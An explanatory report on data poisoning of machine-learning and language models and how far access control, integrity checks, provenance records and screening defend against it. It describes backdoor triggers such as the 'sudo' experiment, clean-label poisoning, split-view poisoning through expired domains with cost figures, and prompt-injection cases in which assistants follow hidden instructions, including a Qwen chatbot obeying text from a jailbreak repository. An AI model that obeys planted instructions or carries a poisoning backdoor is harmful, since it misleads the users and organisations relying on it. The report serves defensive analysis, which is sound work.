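# Can existing cybersecurity methods defend AI systems against data poisoning while analysts adapt?

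## What data poisoning is and what defences already exist

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. The attacker may add, change or remove training examples. Security analysts, who already monitor, investigate and respond to attacks on an organisation's systems, will probably have to detect these attacks and repair the damage. Their existing methods, such as access control, integrity checks, screening, testing and incident response, were developed for other threats. Can analysts rely on those methods while they learn to deal with poisoning, or do they need tools that they do not yet have?

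### How a model learns, and where data enters

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a training procedure that lets a model learn the rules from data. The procedure shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over thousands or billions of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and nobody can find them by reading the source code. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, states that models "learn their decision logic from data". An attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore manipulate the logic.

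A large language model takes in data at several stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, more than any team of reviewers can read. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a particular purpose on a much smaller dataset, such as a collection of good answers written by people. Developers also collect feedback by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to favour the ones people prefer. These later stages use less data, and the data is of higher quality, but NIST points out that developers may recruit large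 numbers of people to supply it, any of whom could be hostile.

Many organisations fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained, or pay an outside firm to do the training. If the data used by that other party was poisoned, the organisation receives a model affected by it but cannot inspect the data itself.

### A spam filter before and after

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a company whose promotional e-mails start landing in a customer's spam folder. A competitor has flooded the customer with junk mail that mentions the company's name, so the customer's filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam.

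Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 messages, each of which the user either kept or reported as spam. The filter scores each word by the share of messages containing it that were reported. It then averages the scores of the words in each new message and sends the message to the spam folder if the average is above 0.50. Suppose a rival then sends twelve junk messages containing the word "Norwood", and the user reports them all. When the filter learns from these reports, the score for "Norwood" rises, which raises the average for a later message from a supplier called Norwood that reads "Norwood spring discount".

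| Word | Spam share before the attack | Spam share after 12 poisoned messages |
|---|---|---|
| Norwood | 0 of 8 messages = 0.00 | 12 of 20 messages = 0.60 |
| spring | 20 of 40 messages = 0.50 | 20 of 40 messages = 0.50 |
| discount | 60 of 80 messages = 0.75 | 60 of 80 messages = 0.75 |
| Average for the message | 0.42 (inbox) | 0.62 (spam folder) |

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, in this case 12. The poison rate is their share of the training data, in this case 12 in 1,012, or about 1.2%. The rival never tampered with the filter or the mail server. The user supplied every label by pressing "report spam" in good faith, and every label was correct.

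### Three aims

Attackers may want to degrade a system's overall performance, which researchers call an availability or indiscriminate attack. Against the same filter, an attacker could send 100 junk messages full of common office words. If "meeting" appeared in 5 spam messages out of 100 before, it now appears in 105 out of 200, and its score climbs from 0.05 to 0.53. Once the scores of enough common words have risen this way, the filter throws out real mail and its owner switches it off. NIST considers this kind of poisoning the easiest to notice, because standard measures of accuracy fall sharply. Crude versions, such as mislabelling examples, may also require poisoning a large share of the data.

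A targeted error is harder to notice because the attacker wants the model to fail on a few chosen inputs and work normally on everything else. In the Norwood case, mail that does not mention Norwood gets the same score as before, so a check on a general sample of mail would probably find nothing. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

The third aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose the attacker sends twelve harmless notes that all contain the made-up word "qv7", and the user keeps them. The filter then gives "qv7" a spam share of zero. A later junk message reading "claim discount", with word scores of 0.70 and 0.75, averages 0.73 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "qv7" lowers the average to 0.48, so the message goes to the inbox. The filter still catches junk without the word.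 Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the poisoned notes are harmless and correctly labelled, and a reviewer who read all twelve would find nothing to object to beyond an odd word.

To use a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker needs influence over the training data and, unlike in some other poisoning attacks, also over the input that the model later receives, because somebody has to present the trigger, as NIST observes. The attacker can then cause the fault at will. Cinà and colleagues recount a well-known demonstration in which a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed limits. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase that switches off the restrictions on harmful answers. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended.

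### Neighbouring attacks that leave the model unchanged

People often use the word "poisoning" for attacks on the material that a model reads after training. Many assistants have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the model consults when it answers. An attacker who adds a false document to the store can corrupt the answers, but the model's parameters do not change, and deleting the document removes the source of the corruption. The same is true of an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between sessions. The effects of poisoned training data last longer, because deleting the bad examples after training does not change a model that has already learned from them.

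Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiting system to approve it for interview. He calls this indirect injection because the applicant has no direct access to the system. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is given to read as a single stream, and just predicts what comes next.

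David C also argues against relying on analogies with older attacks, a warning that applies to poisoning too. Security staff tend to treat prompt injection as similar to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises teams to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. A team that trusted the comparison with SQL injection would instead buy a filter and assume the problem was solved.

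The categories overlap in practice. An instruction on a malicious web page can hijack an assistant, and a later crawl can add the same page to a training set. An analyst who sees strange output therefore has to find out whether the cause is in the prompt, the store, the memory or the parameters, because the remedies are very different.

### Five existing methods and what they take for granted

Access control governs who may read or change what. It usually follows the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. It works against an intruder or an insider who tries to access more than their job requires.

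Integrity checks detect altered files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file does. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since. Both help keep a trustworthy record of where data came from and what happened to it, known as its provenance.

In everyday security work, screening means scanning mail and downloads for malicious items. For training data, it means examining the examples and removing poisoned ones before training. Both kinds of screening work only if malicious items look different from harmless ones, and stricter screening raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged.

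Testers look for flaws that others can reproduce. If a tester finds an input that crashes a program, a colleague can run the same input and see the same crash. This only works if the tester has some way to find the input. After an attack succeeds, incident responders contain the damage, trace the cause and restore the system. They typically fix the flaw with a patch, a small correction to the code.

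These defences would have done little against the twelve Norwood messages. The rival had no account on the system and didn't need one. The stored messages haven't changed since they arrived, so every hash matches. Each one is ordinary spam. A tester would have found the problem only by trying a Norwood message. Afterwards there is no faulty code to patch, so somebody has to find the twelve messages and retrain the filter without them.

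A spam filter that learns from incoming mail is about as exposed as a model can be, so that example alone doesn't support broad conclusions. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, which only a handful of staff can edit, is much less exposed. An outsider who wants to poison those records has to break in or recruit one of the staff, so access control and integrity checks apply fully. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues recommend access control, monitoring and audit trails against poisoning, citing design principles that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Only trusted people should be able to modify and validate training data, and a log of who handled which data lets the defender trace a culprit later.

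### The joint guidance of May 2025

Governments have put much of this into official advice. Six agencies in four countries wrote *AI Data Security*. The US agencies were the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The others were the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of these organisations buy or adapt models and have no say in how a developer assembled the pretraining data.

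The core of the document is a list of ten practices, nearly all of which a security manager with no machine learning experience would recognise. They cover where data comes from, whether anyone has altered it, who may access it, how to encrypt, store and delete it, and how to keep reassessing the risk. The agencies refer readers to SP 800-53, NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, for more detail on general practice. The practice most specific to machine learning is the use of privacy-preserving techniques, whose main purpose is to prevent leaks of sensitive data. The list includes no figures for how much poisoning any of the ten would prevent.

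Later, in its treatment of particular risks, the document covers measures aimed at poisoning itself, such as searching the data for statistical anomalies before training. The agencies write that filtering bad material out of web-scale data is still a research problem, so they cannot prescribe exact methods, and they call the work "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data to avoid using it for now.

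### Is AI just software?

The choice of defences reflects a disagreement about what kind of problem poisoning is. One position is that AI is software and that ordinary security carries over. Lai and Spring argued this in a post for CISA, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which OODA Loop summarised in August 2023 in *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI*. They ask AI developers to apply the practices that the software community already expects, and to do so at every stage of a product's life, from design and data management to incident handling and retirement.

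They argue that AI engineers have, through neglect, built up too much technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts create later. They also argue that a sensible attacker who wants to change a model's output can get the same result by breaking into the server through a known vulnerability, so defences specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure.

That second argument is strong for many attacks but weaker for poisoning. The rival with twelve e-mails spends less effort than a break-in would take, and securing the server would not have stopped him. Lai and Spring accept that managing data for AI differs in important ways from managing it for other software, that some security practices will need additions, and that problems specific to AI will remain after developers have done everything else. They give misleading inputs and leaks of private data as examples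 of such problems, but not poisoned training data.

The opposing position is that poisoning exploits learning itself and so needs other tools. NIST holds that the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that traditional software faces. For example, when the spam filter starts treating Norwood as a source of junk after twelve junk messages, its code is working as designed. The same messages would have been useful evidence if Norwood had really started sending junk. The difference lies in the sender's purpose, which the filter cannot observe.

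NIST also contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Most defences were adopted because they appeared to work in practice, and new attacks may defeat them.

Researchers have nevertheless studied specialised defences extensively. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers on poisoning attacks and defences from the preceding 15 years. Cinà and colleagues sort the defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and recommend combining them with standard security measures, which alone "may not be sufficient". They also report that a given defence generally counters only one attack, and that few researchers have tested defences against an attacker who knows how they work. Even these advocates of specialised defences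 consider them immature, which is a good reason for an analyst to keep using standard measures.

There is little dispute that ordinary controls come first. How much danger remains after that is unsettled, and depends heavily on whether an attacker must break a rule to get poison into the data. NIST is trying to write controls that serve both views. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports on a concept paper in which NIST describes AI risks as "distinct from traditional software" and proposes to address them by adapting SP 800-53. NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and it covers training data among other components. In a draft outline dated January, meant for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive models, NIST (2026) was still asking readers which further controls to include.

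## How new the threat is and where it has occurred

Researchers have studied data poisoning since the 1980s, but many more organisations are now exposed to it. Publicly confirmed attacks on real systems are still rare, and several of the best-known cases probably did not involve training data.

### From theory to language models

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for almost any learning problem, no method can guarantee an error rate of ε if an adversary controls a share of ε/(1+ε) or more of the training examples. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the data. For an error rate of 1%, it is just under 1%. The proof assumes the worst possible adversary, and real attackers are usually weaker, but it means that a better algorithm alone cannot solve the problem.

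Security researchers began studying data poisoning in 2006. That year, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Marco Barreno and colleagues, distinguished attacks that change what a system learns from attacks that only probe a finished system. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song also published *Paragraph*, which described attacks on programs that learned to recognise worms (malicious software that copies itself between machines). These programs looked for byte strings shared by captured copies of a worm. An attacker could add meaningless strings to the early copies, wait for the program to learn them, and then release copies without them. SiliconANGLE's *Data poisoning is the latest threat for generative AI models* (2023) also traces poisoning to 2006, but under the name Polygraph, one of the systems that Newsome, Karp and Song attacked.

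In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed that an attacker could calculate the most damaging example instead of guessing it. They attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples. They started with one false example and kept adjusting it in whichever direction raised the classifier's error most. In a test on handwritten digits, adding one such example to 100 genuine ones raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

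The stop-sign demonstration described earlier comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg brought backdoors to wide attention. They focused on the risk to companies that pay someone else to train a model, and found that a backdoor could survive when the customer retrained the model for a related task.

Since 2023, much of the research has been about language models. One group showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy of the site, so the copy would include the false text even if volunteers soon removed it. Nover reported in *Warning your AI data might be poisoned* that researchers still considered the danger mostly hypothetical.

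In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that made data poisoning look more practical. According to ExecutiveGov, the researchers put the trigger word "sudo" into training documents to teach models to produce gibberish whenever the word appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model tested, however much clean data was also used. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, and so would need more poisoned documents for a larger dataset. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 250 is 0.00025%. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, although press accounts often say the result applies to models of any size. Gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than most attackers would want.

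### Who is exposed now

People were manipulating shared sources of information before language models existed. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites political editing campaigns on Wikipedia and websites built to raise other sites' search rankings. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning differs from ordinary propaganda because its victims may never see the planted material. A reader who doubts a Wikipedia article can check its sources and editing history, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually cannot find out which documents shaped it.

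In 2006 the obvious targets were spam filters and security products, because few other systems learned from material that outsiders supplied. Now ordinary office work depends on models trained largely on the public web. Over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, according to *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Anyone can publish a web page, and attackers can sometimes predict when a crawler will collect it, as Patrick Fussell, who leads an IBM team that simulates attacks, points out in CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026).

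Many organisations also share the same models, so if an attacker poisons one during pretraining, the fault may reach every business that builds on it. An attacker who misled one company's worm detector in 2006 harmed just that company.

The largest models may not be the easiest targets, because their developers filter and review data before training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that models in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive to attackers, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. Attackers need less poisoned data to skew a small dataset, though they may also find it harder to access.

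### Early cases: Tay and Gmail

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Users had sent it a flood of racist and obscene messages, and it had started to post similar ones. Cisco attributes this to Tay's learning from users' posts. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but gave few technical details. Some of the worst posts were messages that users had asked Tay to repeat, which it could do without learning anything from them. The incident was therefore probably a mixture of poisoning and misuse. It was easy to detect because the posts were public.

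The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer example. Elie Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, reported at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. In a reversal of the Norwood attack, spammers used a button available to every user to report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. A Forcepoint executive wrote in TechRadar's *Unravelling the threat of data poisoning to generative AI* that the attacks let malicious mail past the filter, but Bursztein called them attempts, so it is unclear how much got through. Google was in a good position to notice the attacks because it collects the reports and can see a sudden surge. Most companies that train on other people's data can't see who supplied it as Google can.

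### DeepSeek R1

The most often cited case for language models concerns R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe how a request that mentioned Pliny's work could make R1 drop its restrictions when the model had no web access. Pliny, who writes under a pseudonym, had published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for more than 25 models in a public code repository. The two concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on that repository.

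They may well be right, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour without inspecting the training data, and their account includes no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from the many public discussions of his work. Even if the repository was in the data, Pliny may have published the jailbreaks simply for people to use, in which case nobody poisoned R1 on purpose. IAPS nevertheless presents the case as a successful backdoor by one person.

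A similar episode involving Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, shows how easily people can mistake another kind of attack for data poisoning. Pliny got a Qwen chatbot to recite obscene song lyrics, and some observers blamed poisoned training data. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks instead attributes it to indirect prompt injection. He says a key phrase led the model's search tool to Pliny's repository, and the model followed the instructions it found there. If he is right, restricting the search tool would fix the problem and retraining the model would not.

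### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. A study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described it as a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, measured how much of the network's material had reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English alone a year later.

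DFRLab calls this number paltry compared with the billions of pages in the archive, but says the articles will almost certainly skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It expects a stronger effect in other languages, where there is less training text to dilute the propaganda. The count shows that the articles are in a place where developers collect data, though some developers may filter them out. The 250-document experiment does not settle how much effect 40,000 articles can have, because it trained models to respond to one trigger, and little genuine text contradicted that training. Propaganda about Ukraine competes with a great deal of honest reporting.

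DFRLab's researchers also found that popular chatbots cite sites in the network, according to ExecutiveGov. A chatbot that cites a page has usually looked it up while answering, so these citations are better evidence of poor source selection than of poisoned training data.

### Campaigns and promotions in 2026

Some people now announce that they are poisoning data. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to link to pages of corrupted material so that AI crawlers will collect it. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) attributes the project to people who work on AI and want to expose its weaknesses. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the person who told the press about the project works for a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous. It also reports that the 250-document experiment inspired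 the group.

Some artists have a narrower aim. They use Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that slightly changes an image's pixels so that a model trained on it may learn, for example, to confuse dogs with cats. The intention is clear in both cases, but there is no public evidence so far that either has damaged a commercial model.

False material can influence chatbots much faster without any training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They had probably found the page by searching the web. Despite the title, this was almost certainly not a case of poisoned training data, because developers do not normally retrain and release their models within a day.

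Microsoft has documented a commercial version, which it calls "AI recommendation poisoning", that alters only an assistant's memory and not the model. Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, including finance, health and legal firms, according to IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. When someone clicked a button, the hidden prompt also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

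Criminals do not seem to have adopted the technique widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that researchers still carry out most demonstrations of memory poisoning. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, another security company, told CSO Online that his company had detected data poisoning in the wild. His example, a malicious script with a line telling any AI reading it that there was nothing to see, is prompt injection under the definitions used here.

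No confirmed new attack on a model's training data seems to have come to light between July and early October 2026. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four main cases: Tay, the Pravda network, the research on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, and a 2018 study in which altered medical data misled a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The last two are researchers' own demonstrations of what an attacker could do.

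### How often it happens

Surveys differ widely on how often AI systems are attacked. Before ChatGPT was released, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% reported seeing somebody circumvent an AI system, but only five of their descriptions were clearly of attacks on machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. Others described data breaches or hijacked computing resources, or were too vague to classify.

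Two in 139 is 1.4%, but the researchers found participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the figure may not hold for industry as a whole. In one of the two cases, workers who labelled training data at a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. They had permission to edit the data.

IO (2025), a company that sells compliance software, announced a much higher figure, saying that 26% of organisations in the UK and US had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported the figure and said people had previously considered such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

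The polling firm Censuswide collected the answers in July and August 2025 from 3,001 security managers, 2,000 of them in the UK. The question was which types of security incident, if any, their business had experienced in the last 12 months. Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, gives these results:

| Type of incident | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
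| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware infection | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
| Deepfakes | 20% |
| Ransomware | 19% |

The survey's finding that poisoning is almost as common as phishing and more common than ransomware is hard to believe. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, while a manager who reports poisoning must somehow have discovered that a model learned from corrupted data. In the same survey, 79% had adopted technologies such as AI and machine learning. If all the victims were in that group, about a third of adopters had suffered poisoning within a year, though many of them presumably use other companies' models and never see the training data.

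The answers about fines also raise doubts, because 71% of respondents reported one for a data breach or data protection violation in the past year. That would be more than 2,100 organisations in this sample alone, far more than the public record of fines suggests. Respondents may also have counted prompt injections, false documents in a retrieval store or ordinary bad data as poisoning, since even experts use the word for all of these. The survey is better evidence that managers worry about poisoning than that a quarter of them have experienced it.

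### Why few reports prove little

The small number of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. Data thieves often leave traces on a network, and criminals who encrypt files want the victim to know, but a targeted error or a backdoor gives no such sign. Dominick Romano, who hosted the online discussions in which the idea behind the DeepSeek case came up, estimated in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect a new model. By then, a company may no longer have the logs that would identify the source.

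If attackers poisoned the models of 100 companies, perhaps 20 companies would notice strange behaviour, 5 of those would trace it to the training data, and 1 would publish what it found. These numbers are invented, but at the same rate, if attackers poisoned the models of only 10 companies, the public would probably not hear of any attack.

Companies that do notice a fault may not be able to tell whether someone caused it deliberately. One participant told Grosse and colleagues about an incident that resembled a poisoning attack, in which a new model performed worse than the previous one. The cause was a misconfigured filter, which had let a single family of malware dominate the training data.

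The same argument is not evidence that attacks are common. Attackers can still get much of what they want through phishing and stolen passwords, and a participant in the same survey considered these traditional attacks more common than poisoning. Fussell told CSO Online that academic studies are more concerning than public incident reports.

Many security chiefs therefore think accidental errors deserve attention first. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes companies that feed their models old e-mails, outdated manuals and databases that contradict one another, which he calls pollution. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning says the only difference between pollution and poisoning is intent.

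That order of priorities is sensible for a company that does not know which documents its models use, although it rests on a few experts' experience rather than measurements. Cleaning up the data would also make some attacks easier to spot, because a company with a record of its sources can ask why an unfamiliar one has appeared. It would not stop a careful attacker, though. A reviewer can find an outdated manual by comparing it with the current one, but an attacker can choose examples that contradict nothing, like the twelve harmless notes containing "qv7".

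## Controlling and verifying who changes the data

An attacker whose examples look harmless still has to get them into the training data. Access control and logging help a great deal if the attacker has to break a rule to do this, for example by editing a database without permission, but they help very little if the attacker only has to publish a web page.

### Routes into the training data

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a pretrained model that another company published to sort incoming patients into urgent and routine. The hospital trains it on 50,000 of its own records, which an outside firm has labelled. Nurses can correct the model's decisions, and the hospital later trains on their corrections. Staff also use an assistant that looks up treatment guidelines in a retrieval store.

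| Route | What the attacker needs | What access control does | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | A stolen password or a software flaw | Blocks many attempts and limits what a stolen account can reach | Logins from strange places, or an account editing records it never touched before |
| Insider | A job that includes editing the data | Limits which records he can edit | His name beside every change, but the changes look like his normal work |
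| Hired labeller | A place on the labelling team | Limits him to the records assigned to him | His labels, entered at a normal pace |
| Supplied dataset or model | Influence over something the supplier used | Nothing before delivery | One authorised download |
| Open web page | A website, or a comment box on someone else's | Nothing | A crawler collecting a page as usual |
| User feedback | A user account | Can cap how much each account submits | Who submitted what and when, so a flood is visible but a trickle is not |
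| Retrieval store | A way to add or edit a document | Keeps out everyone who is not on the list of editors | Who added each document, or nothing unusual if the store collects public pages |

Security teams designed access control to stop break-ins, and it works as well against an intruder who wants to change training data as against one who wants to steal it. Least privilege reduces the number of accounts an intruder could use to change the data. The program that trains the hospital's model needs to read the records but not change them, so an intruder who takes over that program should be unable to alter any labels. If he steals the password of a clerk who is allowed to edit records, he will get in, but the log may then show 300 changes at three in the morning from someone who usually makes 20 a day. Analysts already look for that sort of pattern.

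The same methods protect a retrieval store if the organisation decides who may write to it. If only five pharmacists can edit the hospital's guidelines, an attacker needs one of their accounts, the log records which account added the false document, and the team can delete that document. If the store automatically collects pages from medical websites, anyone who can write on those websites can write to the store. Some stores fall in between because they index shared folders or incoming mail. Anyone who knows the address of an indexed inbox can add a document by e-mail, and the mail server will record an ordinary delivery.

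These controls also only partly protect feedback. The hospital authorises its nurses to correct the model, and it can see who made each correction. A nurse who submits 300 corrections in one night will stand out, as the floods of false reports to Gmail did, but one who submits three a shift for 100 shifts will not. The NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to protect feedback to the same standard as other training data, and to retest the model each time they add feedback.

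The hospital's logs for the pretrained model contain one download from a known company. Any problem with the training data would have arisen on other people's systems, or on the public web, where no system would have flagged or blocked it.

### Insiders and hired labellers

An insider doesn't need to defeat access control. The survey by Grosse and colleagues, for example, reports that labellers sabotaged their work. The NSA guidance tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it is acquired, but gives little detail on how.

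One defence is to limit how much data any one person can affect. Suppose the labelling firm divides the hospital's 50,000 records among 20 people, 2,500 each, and one of them wants the model to treat a rare heart condition as routine. If 200 records mention the condition and he can choose which records to label, he can mislabel all 200, but if the firm assigns records at random, he will receive about 10 of them. Random assignment costs the firm almost nothing and cuts the number he can mislabel by about 95%, though it does less against someone who wants to make the model worse in general.

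Another way is to have a second person check the work. Suppose the same labeller mislabels 50 of his 2,500 records, and a colleague relabels a random 100 of them. That sample will include about two of the false labels. Honest labellers also disagree, perhaps on five records in every 100, so the firm will see about seven disagreements instead of five, and that difference could easily be chance. Relabelling every record would check all 50 false labels, but it would double the cost of labelling.

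The finished dataset changes less often, so a strict rule is more practical there. The hospital can follow another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and require one person to propose a change and another to approve it before it takes effect. Two people can still collude, and an approver who sees 200 routine corrections a day may stop reading them.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

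Access control protects data only while it stays inside the system that enforces the rules. People copy data, move it to cloud services and send it to contractors, and someone could alter a copy without touching the original. Integrity checks are meant to detect such changes. The NSA and its partners recommend hashes, digital signatures and a provenance record that people can add to but not rewrite. The hospital would use all three together in four steps.

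1. When the hospital approves the dataset, a program computes a hash of every record and puts the hashes in a list. With SHA-256, a standard method, each hash is 32 bytes long however large the record is, so the list for 50,000 records takes up 1.6 megabytes. If someone later changes one label from "urgent" to "routine", that record's hash will no longer match the list.

2. Someone who can change a record may be able to change the list as well, so the data manager signs the list. The signing program computes a single hash of the whole list and then signs that hash with a private key that only the manager holds, the same procedure that *Sentry* (2025) describes for models. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot sign an altered list.

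3. When a clerk corrects a record, the system keeps the old version and adds the new one as a separate entry, which the clerk signs. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If anyone deletes or alters an old entry, the next one no longer matches. An intruder could still cut off the most recent entries, so the hospital should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

4. Before each training run, a program recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures. If the database fails the check, the agencies advise the organisation to abort the run and audit the whole database.

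When everything matches, the hospital knows who approved the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the data is harmless. A clerk who takes a bribe can sign a false label with his own key, and the signature will be valid. If a labeller at the outside firm entered false labels before the hospital computed its first hash, the list will protect those false labels from alteration. The agencies similarly say that content credentials, which are signed details of a photo's or video's origin and edits, can't show on their own whether the content is true.

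The records are still worth keeping when they fail to stop an insider, because his signature stays on every change he made and investigators can use it later. But the records are supposed to be permanent, which conflicts with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that organisations may have to remove old material, and the law may also require a hospital to delete a patient's data.

### Buying an expired domain

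*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies a serious weakness in public datasets that hashes could have prevented. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images themselves would be expensive and might break privacy or copyright law. Every developer who uses such a list downloads the images again. A developer who does so two years later may get different images from those the maintainer saw when compiling the list. The researchers call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

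The attack is simple because people rent domain names and sometimes stop paying. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in the list, but can pair each one with any picture. This breaks no rule, and every developer's logs will record a normal download from an address on an approved list.

Carlini and colleagues calculated what this would cost. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images, for $1,000. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day it was released. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and by then $1,000 would have bought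 control of 0.1% of the images.

The researchers tested whether so few images would matter by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of cases. A different set of 1,000 made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image as unsuitable in more than 90% of cases.

They also bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error message. When they looked for signs that someone had already used this attack, they found one suspicious domain in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

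Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer computes them before the domain changes hands and the developer checks them. The maintainer adds each image's hash to the list, and the developer's download program discards any image that doesn't match. Two old collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but among the six most popular download programs for each, the researchers found only one that could check them. The maintainers of the LAION-5B collection had published hashes of only the addresses and captions, so a replaced image would have passed the check.

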